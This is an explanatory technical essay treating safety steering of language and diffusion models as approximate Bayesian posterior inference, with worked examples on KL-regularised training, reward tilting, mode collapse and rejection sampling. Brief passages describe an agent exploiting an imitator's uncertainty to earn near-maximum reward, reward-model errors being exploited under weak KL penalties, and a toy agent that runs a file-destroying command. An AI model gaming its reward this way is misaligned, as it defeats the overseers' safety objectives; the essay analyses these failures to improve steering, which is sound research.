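# Safety Steering as Approximate Posterior Inference, and Where the Approximation Fails

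## Background on generators, Bayes' rule and inverse problems

Safety steering changes what a generative model produces, either during generation or by further training, so that unsafe outputs become rarer. A generative model is a neural network that has learned a probability distribution over texts or images from examples and can draw new ones from it. Bayesian statistics defines the goal of steering exactly. The unsteered model supplies the prior, and a safety classifier, a second network that estimates whether an output is safe, supplies the likelihood. The steered outputs should follow the resulting posterior. Sampling from that posterior exactly is rarely feasible, so practical methods approximate it.

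Engineers who reconstruct images from incomplete measurements, such as hospital scans, face the same calculation. Many of them now use pretrained image generators as priors and make some of the same approximations as safety steering. In small test problems, they can compare the result with the correct posterior, so their findings may reveal errors that steering methods also make. Understanding these findings requires some basic probability and a rough idea of how the generators work.

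### Bayes' rule

Suppose 10% of a model's answers to some prompt are unsafe, and a classifier passes 95% of the safe answers and 20% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 855 of the 900 safe ones and 20 of the 100 unsafe ones pass. So 20 of the 875 passing answers are unsafe, or about 2.3%.

Bayes' rule is the same arithmetic in symbols. For an unknown x and an observation y,

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

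The prior p(x) is the probability of x before observing y, and the posterior p(x | y) is its probability afterwards. The likelihood p(y | x) is the probability of observing y given x. The denominator, 0.875 in the example, only makes the posterior sum to one, so people often drop it and write p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) p(x), where ∝ means "proportional to".

The denominator in Bayes' rule takes one line to compute when there are only two kinds of answer, but when x ranges over every possible image or text, it is a sum with far more terms than any computer could add up. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the need to avoid computing this sum directly motivates many of the generative model designs in use.

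### Autoregressive language models

Most language models are autoregressive: they write from left to right, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The network reads the prompt and the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A program draws one token from that list, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) gives in its general form:

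p(w_1, …, w_N) = p(w_1) × p(w_2 | w_1) × … × p(w_N | w_1, …, w_{N−1})

If a three-token answer has step probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the model produces it 9% of the time. Training raises the probability p of the token that came next in human text. In practice, training minimises the sum of −log p over all positions, as in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), because logarithms turn the product of step probabilities into a sum.

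Each factor already sums to one over the vocabulary, so the product needs no rescaling. This makes an autoregressive model an unusually convenient prior, because anyone with access to its token probabilities can compute exactly how likely the model is to write a given text.

Steering is difficult because a safety classifier classifies a finished text, whereas the model has to pick each token before the rest exists. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) point out in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that an autoregressive model never revisits a token, so an early mistake stays in the text and affects everything after it.

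### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from noise and cleans up the whole output over many steps. To train one, a program takes a real image x_0 and adds random noise to it:

x_t = x_0 + σ_t z

Here z is standard Gaussian noise, x_t is the noisy state at time t, and σ_t sets the amount of noise. (Many implementations also shrink x_0 as t grows, which changes the constants below but not the idea.) At large t the image is no longer visible. The network learns to remove the noise, and generation starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The standard early version needed about 1,000 steps, according to Lai and colleagues.

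The network in effect learns the score, ∇ log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the distribution of noisy images at time t. The score is a gradient that gives the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises its log probability fastest. It is useful because it removes the troublesome denominator. The logarithm turns this constant factor into an added constant, whose gradient is zero.

The score also yields a guess at the clean image, through an identity called Tweedie's formula:

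E[x_0 | x_t] = x_t + σ_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)

The left side is the predicted clean output, which is the average of all clean images that could lie behind x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) proves the formula as follows. If the clean image were known to be x_0, the gradient of the log probability of x_t would be (x_0 − x_t)/σ_t², which points from the noisy image towards the clean one. Because x_0 is unknown, the true score is the average of these gradients over the plausible clean images, with the same weights. Rearranging that average gives the formula. A clean-image prediction can therefore be converted into a score prediction, and vice versa.

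The average of several possible clean images may not itself be a possible clean image. Suppose a clean "image" is a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let σ_t = 1. If x_t = 0.5, Bayes' rule gives +1 a probability of 73%, so the predicted clean output is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, a value no clean image has. With real pictures the same effect produces blur, and Lai and colleagues note that it is worst at high noise levels, where many different clean images remain plausible. Diffusion posterior sampling, a widely used method in imaging, scores this average when it steers, so it may be scoring a picture that the model would never produce.

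The spread around the average can also be computed, at least in principle. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) gives the companion formula, which obtains the covariance of the clean image from the derivative of the score. In the toy world, the variance at x_t = 0.5 is 0.79, a clear sign that the average, 0.46, poorly represents the two possible clean values.

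Text has no natural equivalent of slightly noisy pixels, so masked diffusion replaces random tokens with a mask symbol and trains the network to fill them in. Kuleshov and colleagues describe this method as the basis of most open-source diffusion language models. Generation starts from a fully masked sequence and fills in some positions at each step, so the choice of a word can depend on words to its right as well as its left.

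### Inverse problems

An inverse problem asks for a cause given its effect. Some process A turns an unknown signal x into a measurement y, with noise on top:

y = A(x) + noise

The task is to recover x. This is called inpainting when A deletes part of a photograph and deblurring when A blurs it. In magnetic resonance imaging, A takes the Fourier transform of the image and keeps only the frequencies that the scanner records. *Briding Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (Janati, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) lists applications from weather forecasting to imaging black holes.

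What these problems have in common is lost information, for which the technical term is "ill-posed". Told only that two numbers add up to 10, nobody can say what they are. Noise aside, every pair with the right sum fits the measurement equally well, and it takes outside knowledge (that both are ages of children in the same class, say) to make some pairs more believable than others. Bayes' rule supplies a place for that knowledge. With Gaussian noise of size σ, the likelihood is

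p(y | x) ∝ exp(−‖y − A(x)‖² / 2σ²)

which is large when x would have produced something close to y. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior, and the posterior is the solution. It is a distribution, because the measurement leaves more than one x standing.

Reporting only the most probable image may be a bad idea, as a medical scan shows. Suppose that, given the scan data, the tissue is healthy with probability 95% and contains a small tumour with probability 5%. The most probable image shows no tumour, the average image shows a faint smudge, and about one in twenty samples from the posterior shows a distinct tumour. Burns and Fridovich-Keil single out such improbable but serious outcomes as a key challenge for posterior sampling. For scientific simulation, Arruda, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference*, similarly put the statistical accuracy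 of the whole distribution ahead of visually pleasing samples. Safety work has similar reasons to care about rare outcomes.

### From scans to safety

The correspondence between the two fields runs as follows.

| Imaging | Safety steering |
|---|---|
| Unknown image x | Finished output x |
| Prior over natural images | Pretrained model, given the prompt |
| Measurement y | The label "safe" |
| Measurement process A | Safety classifier |
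| Measurement noise | The classifier's uncertainty |

The earlier example illustrates the last row. The classifier there passed 95% of safe answers and 20% of unsafe ones, and a pass cut the probability of an unsafe answer from 10% to 2.3%. With a less accurate classifier that passes 60% of safe answers and 40% of unsafe ones, the probability falls only to 6.9%. Similarly, the noisier a scanner is, the closer the posterior stays to the prior.

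A classifier is not the only possible source of a likelihood. Developers often have a reward model instead, a network that gives each response a single number, higher for responses that people prefer. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a human verdict on each pair, and convert the difference in scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

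If *a* leads by 2 points, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. Adding 100 to every score would change none of these probabilities, so a score of 3 does not by itself correspond to any particular probability of being safe. The reward can still be used as the log likelihood. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes reward training this way, with the pretrained model as the prior.

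*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a single target for all these cases, the pretrained distribution multiplied by exp(r(x)/β) and rescaled, where β controls how strongly the reward r counts. In an inverse problem, r is the logarithm of a known likelihood. When the aim is a certain label, r is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, and with β = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule again. In alignment, r is typically a learned score. The mathematics of sampling is the same for each of these choices of r, so results about blurred photographs can apply to chatbots.

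The most important difference between imaging and safety steering is that the physics of the measurement is known in imaging. Burns and Fridovich-Keil can assume a known A because engineers built the scanner, and the likelihood then follows from A and the noise. There is no known equation for safety. As Uehara and colleagues observe, a classifier often has to be learned from labelled examples, and it inherits whatever those examples miss. Sampling the posterior perfectly therefore solves the imaging problem, apart from any error in the prior, but in steering it also reproduces the classifier's mistakes.

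Researchers sometimes approximate or learn the likelihood in inverse problems too. Noise in low-dose X-ray tomography typically follows a Poisson distribution, but analysts often treat it as Gaussian for convenience. In some sciences, which Arruda and colleagues cover, a simulator can generate observations for any x but cannot give their probability, so researchers learn the likelihood from simulated pairs. They still have an advantage over a safety team, because they can generate new pairs for as long as their computing budget lasts, while labels for harmful text depend on somebody's judgement.

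A smaller difference is that a scanner's measurement comes from the world, whereas whoever steers the model chooses the label "safe" in advance and the calculation treats it as an observation. The label also provides very little information. A scan may consist of thousands of numbers that determine most of an image, while "safe" rules out some answers and barely distinguishes among the rest. A correct posterior should therefore usually keep much of the original model's variety.

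### Distances between distributions

To say how badly a sampler misses the posterior, one needs a distance between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the most common choice:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

KL(p ‖ q) is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of how much more probable each output is under p than under q, measured on a logarithmic scale. It is zero only if p and q agree, and it is not symmetric. Suppose the correct posterior splits evenly between two styles of safe answer, and a faulty sampler produces only the first. KL(posterior ‖ sampler) is infinite, because the sampler gives zero probability to something that should happen half the time. KL(sampler ‖ posterior) is just log 2, about 0.69, because it averages only over outputs the sampler produces, all of which are acceptable.

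Reward training uses the second version. Developers commonly train a language model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the pretrained model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that this is equivalent to minimising KL(trained model ‖ target), where the target is the pretrained distribution multiplied by the exponential of the reward and rescaled. This training is therefore also approximate Bayesian inference. If the network cannot match the target exactly, this divergence penalises it only lightly for leaving out a style.

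Total variation distance is easier to interpret:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For the sampler with the missing style it is 0.5, whichever distribution comes first. If the distance between steered outputs and the correct posterior is 0.01, then the probability of every class of outputs is within one percentage point of its correct value. That guarantee is weak for rare harms, because an output that should appear once in 10,000 answers could still appear about once in 100.

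## What it means to condition a model on safety

"Conditioning on safety" has several meanings, which a simplified example with four possible responses can show. Suppose people ask a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The unsteered model gives a helpful answer 50% of the time, a refusal 10% of the time, a borderline answer (accurate, but with more chemical detail than most people need) 30% of the time, and a harmful answer 10% of the time. A safety classifier estimates the probability of being safe as 0.95 for the helpful answer, 1.00 for the refusal, 0.60 for the borderline answer and 0.02 for the harmful one.

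### Three targets

Hard conditioning divides responses into safe and unsafe ones and removes the unsafe ones:

p_hard(x) ∝ p(x) · 1[x is safe]

The indicator 1[x is safe] equals 1 for a safe response and 0 for any other. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) specifies safety this way, using a set of undesired responses and an oracle that recognises them, such as a fine-tuned language model or a human moderator. If only the helpful answer and the refusal count as safe, conditioning keeps their odds at five to one and raises their probabilities to 0.833 and 0.167.

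Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use this target to train models that write mathematical proofs, with a proof checker as the indicator. They point out that among all distributions that contain only acceptable responses, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the prior. For any such distribution q,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_hard) + log(1 / P(safe))

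where P(safe) is the prior probability of the whole safe set, here 0.6. The last term is the same for every q, so the left side is smallest when q equals p_hard.

The drawback is that the result depends heavily on the choice of threshold. A slightly more lenient threshold would readmit the borderline answer with its full prior weight, raising its probability from 0 to 0.333, which is higher than it was before steering.

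Soft conditioning avoids the threshold by weighting each response by its probability of being safe:

p_soft(x) = p(x) · p(safe | x) / P(safe)

*BRAIn* (2024), a method for training language models from feedback, has a target of this form, with a yes-or-no variable for whether an output is good. In our example, the four products of prior and likelihood are 0.475, 0.100, 0.180 and 0.002. Their sum, 0.757, is now P(safe), and dividing each product by it gives posterior probabilities of 0.627, 0.132, 0.238 and 0.003. The harmful answer almost disappears, while the refusal becomes only slightly more likely. Hard conditioning is the special case in which every p(safe | x) is 0 or 1.

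The tilted distribution is Uehara and colleagues' general target, which accepts any reward r:

p_β(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so exp(r/β) can be a likelihood only if r is never positive. Levine (2018) notes in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that this restriction is weak, because if the reward has an upper bound, one can subtract the bound from every reward and the rescaling cancels the change. But this only makes exp(r/β) the probability of some event, which may have little to do with safety. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) show in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that to obtain the safety posterior, the reward has to be the log-probability that the response is good. More precisely, r(x)/β has to equal log p(safe | x), apart from a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt.

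A developer who forgets the logarithm and uses p(safe | x) as the reward, with β = 1, gets a much weaker filter. The harmful answer still has a probability of 4.6%, about 17 times its probability under the soft posterior.

| Response | Prior | p(safe) | Hard | Soft | Tilted with r = p(safe) | Maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.833 | 0.627 | 0.584 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.167 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 1 |
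| Borderline | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.238 | 0.247 | 0 |
| Harmful | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0 |

The last column shows the result of simply maximising the probability of safety. The model always refuses, because 1.00 is more than 0.95.

With the correct logarithmic reward, the weight of a response is p(safe | x)^(1/β). At β = 1/2 this is the square of the probability, which amounts to requiring "safe" verdicts from two independent judges. With a reward of 1 for safe responses and 0 for unsafe ones, the tilted distribution approaches hard conditioning as β shrinks, as Kruszewski and colleagues prove. If the helpful answer and the refusal get the reward, the other two responses together keep 20% of the probability at β = 1 and 0.003% at β = 0.1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the tilted distribution gives some probability to every output the prior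 can produce, and presents this as a protection against mode collapse. It also means that finite rewards can make a harmful answer rare but cannot rule it out.

### KL-regularised training as Bayesian inference

Developers rarely start by writing down a posterior. They use reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model so that its own outputs earn more reward, with the usual KL penalty. If q is the distribution of the trained model's outputs, the objective is

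J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q is the average over outputs drawn from q. The proof that the tilted distribution maximises this objective needs only a few lines of algebra. Both terms are averages over q, so they fit into one sum:

J(q) = Σ q(x) [ r(x) − β log( q(x) / p(x) ) ]

Next, take β outside the sum and write r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β):

J(q) = −β Σ q(x) log( q(x) / (p(x) exp(r(x)/β)) )

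The denominator inside the logarithm is the tilted distribution before rescaling. It equals Z · p_β(x), where Z is the sum of p(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all responses. Separating out Z gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p_β)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) goes through the same steps for agents that act over many turns. Training cannot change β log Z, because it does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p_β, so p_β is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026) emphasises in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that the proof needs no calculus. It does require Z to be finite, which an upper bound on the reward guarantees.

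Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same result using calculus. An intermediate step shows that r(x) − β log(q(x)/p(x)) has the same value for every response at the optimum, because otherwise moving a little probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the objective. With r = log p(safe | x) and β = 1, this value is log 0.757, or −0.278, for all four responses.

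The same reward and β give the following scores:

| Model | Expected reward | KL from prior | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −0.570 | 0 | −0.570 |
| Hard conditioning | −0.043 | 0.511 | −0.554 |
| Always refusing | 0 | 2.303 | −2.303 |
| Soft posterior | −0.164 | 0.114 | −0.278 |

Always refusing earns the highest reward and has by far the worst objective, because the prior refuses only one time in ten.

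If a neural network cannot represent the target exactly, training looks for the distribution with the smallest KL(q ‖ posterior) among those it can represent. Statisticians call this variational inference. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* derives the training objective from this idea directly. Let O be a yes-or-no variable with p(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x)), and consider log p(O = 1), the log-probability that an output of the unsteered model is acceptable. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so for any q

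log p(O = 1) = log Σ q(x) · p(x) exp(r(x)) / q(x) ≥ E_q[r(x)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The right side is the training objective with β = 1, usually called the evidence lower bound. The two sides differ by KL(q ‖ posterior). In the example, the left side is log 0.757, and the right side equals it when q is the soft posterior.

The variable O comes from "control as inference", a framework for decision-making that Levine's tutorial sets out. Each step an agent takes has one such variable, and conditioning on all of them being 1 gives the agent's behaviour. Dymetman notes that researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning derived the exponential form years before language model developers, who largely rediscovered it.

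Z is usually unknown, so we can't compute how far a trained model is from the target posterior. But the objective differs from that distance only by a constant and a change of scale, so the method with the higher objective produces a model closer to the posterior. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the objective to compare training methods.

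*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* also concludes that choosing a target distribution and approximating it are separate tasks that can fail separately. A developer may choose a reward that misses what people want, or may choose a good one and sample badly from the resulting distribution. Methods that steer generation without changing the network can approximate the same target distribution. The simplest is to discard unacceptable outputs and sample again.

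### What fails without the KL term

Without the penalty, the objective is the average reward, which is highest when the model always gives the single best-scoring response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse and argues that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration of possible responses. Researchers have observed less fluent and more repetitive output after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

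The paper gives two reasons why a translator needs more than the single best translation. The spread of a model's outputs shows how uncertain the model is, which matters when mistakes have serious consequences, and the most probable output is often of poor quality.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the collapse to the objective. A KL penalty opposes the pressure toward collapse but doesn't remove it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that when the penalty is weak, the target distribution can concentrate on few outputs.

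If a yes-or-no reward gives 1 to both the helpful answer and the refusal, every mixture of the two is optimal, so the objective does not determine which mixture training will reach. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that under certain conditions, RL without a KL term converges to the optimal mixture closest to the starting model, which is the hard posterior. This happens because the model learns from its own outputs. If it trains only on the successful ones, they keep their relative odds.

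Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using a success signal and no explicit penalty. Its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, whereas supervised training on external answers lowered them substantially. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own samples, and finds that KL regularisation does not explain it.

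This weakens the case for an explicit penalty when the reward is binary, but does not remove it. The proof assumes a convex family of models, which neural networks generally do not form. A model can also keep its benchmark scores while its answers become less varied, and Kruszewski and colleagues warn that nothing safeguards diversity without the penalty. If the safety score is graded, it rates the refusal above the helpful answer, so without the penalty the optimum is again to refuse every time.

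### Why the posterior might be the right target

The algebra shows which distribution is optimal under the training objective, but developers need a separate reason to want that distribution. The argument for it has three disputable premises: the prior is worth keeping, the score is a log-likelihood of safety, and one conditioning event captures what safety requires.

### The prior is worth keeping

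A pretrained model has learned grammar, facts and many ways of answering the same question. Conditioning on safety changes the model's behavior only where the safety label requires it, which is useful if most of that behavior is already good.

One objection is that conditioning preserves the prior's faults as well. If two in five of the helpful answers contain a factual error that the classifier ignores, two in five still will after conditioning. Conditioning also cannot supply an excellent answer that the model never gives. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that KL-regularised training only reweights responses that the original model supports. Developers can condition on accuracy too, or improve the prior by further training, which works for faults that somebody has noticed and can detect automatically.

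*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a more serious problem. A pretrained model imitates people, and staying close to the imitation does not guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time because it cannot be sure of this. A trained model that matches the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the person, because the model sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

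Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator. After a simple event that has no precedent in its history, such an imitator must assign non-negligible probability to people starting to behave differently, even in ways they never would. An agent can exploit this to earn nearly the maximum reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitator, however safely the imitated people behaved. When Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to look for the effect, the results were bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody can yet compute it in practice.

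This danger depends on the strength of the steering. Since p(safe | x) is at most 1, soft conditioning multiplies the probability of any response by at most 1/P(safe), which is 1.32 in the example. An alarming response that the imitator gives one time in a million would still be extremely rare. This limit becomes useless if safe responses are rare under the prior, or if a small β lets the reward outweigh the prior. Cohen and colleagues' objection therefore applies mainly to strong optimisation.

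### The score is a log-likelihood

Score differences in a reward model trained on comparisons are log odds, which differ greatly from log-probabilities when the probability is close to 1. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that people would prefer to some reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Most readers would hardly notice the difference between them, but training on the raw reward with β = 1 multiplies the probability of the better response relative to the other by ten. If the reward is the log-probability instead, the factor is 1.01.

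The same mistake would distort the four-response example. If we use log odds as the reward, and lower the refusal's probability of being safe from 1.00 to 0.999 so that its odds are finite, the model refuses 91% of the time, close to what pure maximisation would produce.

Wang and colleagues repair this by defining a good response as one that people would prefer to a fixed reference, such as "I can't answer that". The preference formula then gives

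log p(good | x) = log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r_ref))) )

where r_ref is the reference's reward. In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, models trained on this transformed reward won more comparisons at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

Fan instead treats exp(r/β) as a "pseudo-likelihood" in a generalised form of Bayes' rule. The optimal distribution stays the same, but the probability it assigns to a response is no longer the probability of that response given that the output is safe. Under either interpretation, the score comes from an imperfect model of human judgement, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) associates smaller KL penalties with more exploitation of that model's errors.

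A philosophical objection is that there is no evidence to condition on. "Safe" is a demand, not a measurement like a scanner's, and updating on a demand may seem odd. A formal reply within Levine's framework is to delete the variable O and multiply the prior by exp(r), which gives identical results. But Bayes' rule then no longer justifies the target, which has to be justified by its closeness to the prior instead.

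Filtering the unsteered model's responses conditions the model on safety exactly. A judge inspects each response, and the verdict "safe" is an actual observation, so the responses that pass follow the posterior given that verdict.

Most steering methods, however, try to reproduce the filter's output without the inspection. Suppose p(safe | x) is the share of users for whom a response is safe, and the borderline answer is safe for 60% of them. A judge who knows each user can deliver only safe responses, of which 62.7% are helpful answers, 13.2% are refusals, and so on. A model that produces the same mixture without knowing the user gives an unsafe response 12.9% of the time, compared with 24.3% for the unsteered model. Even a perfect sample from the safety posterior can therefore be unsafe.

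### One conditioning event suffices

Safety covers several problems that call for different remedies. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) sketches a system that rewrites subtly toxic answers, replaces invented facts with an admission of ignorance, and refuses other unsafe requests. A single "safe" label cannot express these preferences, and it doesn't reward usefulness.

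Developers can respond by conditioning on helpfulness as well as safety. The probability that a response is both safe and helpful is the product of the two probabilities, if the two judgements are independent given the response. Suppose the probability of being helpful is 0.9 for the helpful answer, 0.1 for the refusal and 0.8 for each of the other two. Conditioning on both properties then lowers the probability of a refusal from 13.2% to 1.7% and leaves that of the harmful answer at 0.3%.

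Wang and colleagues show why adding raw rewards is a poor substitute for multiplying probabilities. One response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but if the properties are independent, the first response is 1.8 times as likely to be good on both. Without independence, separate reward models cannot determine the joint probability. Someone also has to define the event that the model is conditioned on, and in practice it is often a rater's approval, which is easier to record than safety.

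Conditioning is harder for agents because outcomes depend partly on events outside the model. Suppose an agent runs a risky command immediately 90% of the time, and half of those runs destroy files. In the other 10% it asks the user first, which is always safe. Conditioning whole episodes on a safe outcome gives the two choices weights of 0.45 and 0.10, so the agent still runs the command 82% of the time. Every run in the conditioned distribution ends safely, because conditioning changes the odds that the command destroys files as well as the agent's choices. With the real odds, the agent would destroy files in 41% of episodes, compared with 45% before steering. Levine describes this as risk-seeking behaviour and corrects it by holding the probabilities of outside events fixed and optimising only the agent's choices. If destroyed files are strictly unacceptable, the corrected agent always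 asks first.

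## The exact steering term and the cost of computing it

A safety posterior is a distribution over finished outputs, but a generator builds each output in many small steps. To sample from the posterior exactly, the generator also needs the look-ahead term at every step, which is the expected likelihood of the finished output given what exists so far. Its formula takes a few lines to derive for either kind of generator, but computing it can be too slow to be practical.

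### The value of a prefix

For text with a yes-or-no safety label, the look-ahead term is the value of the prefix, V(prefix), which is the probability that the unsteered model will finish that partial text safely. If the model finishes it many times, the fraction of safe completions approaches V(prefix). With a graded classifier, V(prefix) is the average of p(safe | x) over the completions.

Bayes' rule gives the next-token probabilities of an exactly steered model:

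p(token | prefix, safe) = p(token | prefix) · p(safe | prefix, token) / p(safe | prefix)

Both probabilities of safety are values, one for the text with the new token and one for the text without it. So

p(token | prefix, safe) = p(token | prefix) · V(new prefix) / V(old prefix)

Suppose an answer can begin with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5, and that 90% of continuations are safe after A but only 30% after B. The value of the empty prefix is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Exact conditioning therefore picks A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, which is the share of safe answers that begin with B. Banning B would exclude those answers and, without steering at later tokens, still leave 10% of outputs unsafe.

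If we multiply the formula over all the tokens of a text, every value cancels except the first and the last, leaving p(x) · p(safe | x) / P(safe), which is the soft posterior. Sampling each token with the exact formula therefore samples whole texts from the soft posterior. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule for any non-negative weight on finished texts, such as exp(r/β), with V as the average weight of the completions.

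The value of a prefix also equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the prior probabilities of the added tokens. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, identify this as a Bellman equation, a recursion that an algorithm can in principle solve backwards from the finished texts. However, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, which is too many to enumerate.

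The recursion is practical when a small summary of the past determines the probabilities of everything that follows. In a finite-state Markov model, the state is that summary, so an algorithm can compute one value per state instead of one per text. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) does this for hidden Markov models, with the condition that certain words appear somewhere in the text. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) explain that the method does not carry over to language models in general, because the next token may depend on the entire prefix and no bounded summary need exist. Conditions on the opening of a text need no such computation, even in these models, because generation can start from the required opening.

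Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, show that a checker that tests only whether a prefix can still become acceptable gives the wrong distribution, even if the checker is perfect. Their model writes strings of zeros and ones by flipping a fair coin, and a string must contain at least one zero. With three digits, the checker changes nothing until the text reads 11, and then it forces a zero. The string 110 therefore appears a quarter of the time and each of the other six valid strings an eighth of the time, whereas the posterior gives all seven the same probability.

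### The extra term in the score

In a diffusion model, the partial output is the noisy state x_t. Bayes' rule at noise level t is

p_t(x_t | safe) = p_t(x_t) · p(safe | x_t) / P(safe)

The label depends on x_t only through the clean image x_0 behind it. So p(safe | x_t) is the average of p(safe | x_0) over the clean images that could lie behind x_t. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes the constant P(safe):

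∇ log p_t(x_t | safe) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log E[p(safe | x_0) | x_t]

The posterior score is the prior score plus the gradient of the log of the look-ahead term. Mathematicians call this way of conditioning a random process Doob's h-transform, where h is the expectation on the right. Uehara and colleagues give the version for a tilted distribution, which replaces the probability with exp(r(x_0)). *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026) treats hard conditioning, where the final output must lie in a given set and h is the probability that it does.

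The toy world in which a clean "image" is either −1 or +1 illustrates the formula. Let +1 be safe with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.3, and take x_t = 0.5 and σ_t = 1 as before. Given x_t, the clean image is +1 with probability 73%, so the look-ahead term is about 0.74. The prior score is −0.04, the gradient of the logarithm of the look-ahead term is 0.32, and the posterior score is their sum, 0.28. Steering therefore moves the sample towards +1, when the unsteered model would hardly move it. We also get 0.28 if we first condition the clean images on safety, which raises the probability of +1 from 0.5 to 0.75, and then compute the score.

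Applying the safety classifier directly to the noisy image would not give this answer because adding noise and reweighting do not commute, as Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*. The extra term reduces to the gradient of the classifier's log-probability only at zero noise. One could sample with that gradient alone, using Langevin dynamics, a random walk that follows the score while adding fresh noise. But this walk can take exponentially long to cross between separate modes, which is the problem that a diffusion model's noise levels are meant to solve.

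The pretrained network supplies the prior score but not the look-ahead term. Porteous and colleagues describe finding that term as an optimal control problem that takes a lot of computation to solve and differs for each new reward. Practical methods approximate the term, for example by scoring a single predicted image. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes classifier guidance as training a separate classifier on noisy images to estimate the term.

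### Rejection sampling

Filtering finished outputs gives exact samples without computing the look-ahead term. With a graded classifier, the filter accepts an output x with probability p(safe | x) and otherwise draws a new one, a procedure called rejection sampling. The probability of drawing x and accepting it is p(x) · p(safe | x), which is the soft posterior before rescaling.

Each draw passes with probability P(safe | prompt), so the procedure takes 1/P(safe | prompt) draws on average. The average is about 1.01 draws if 99% of the model's answers to a prompt are safe, 1.32 in the household cleaner example, and 10,000 if only one answer in 10,000 is safe.

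Safety is therefore the easy case of posterior sampling as long as the model already behaves well, because most answers to an ordinary prompt pass as safe. Imaging is usually harder because a random image has to match every measurement at once. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, give a bound on the computation rejection sampling needs for m measurements with noise of size β. The bound is exponential in m, with a base that grows like 1/β.

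A developer can also limit the number of draws and return a refusal if they all fail. With k draws, the total variation distance from the posterior is at most (1 − P(safe))^k. If half the answers are safe, ten draws bring the distance below 0.1%.

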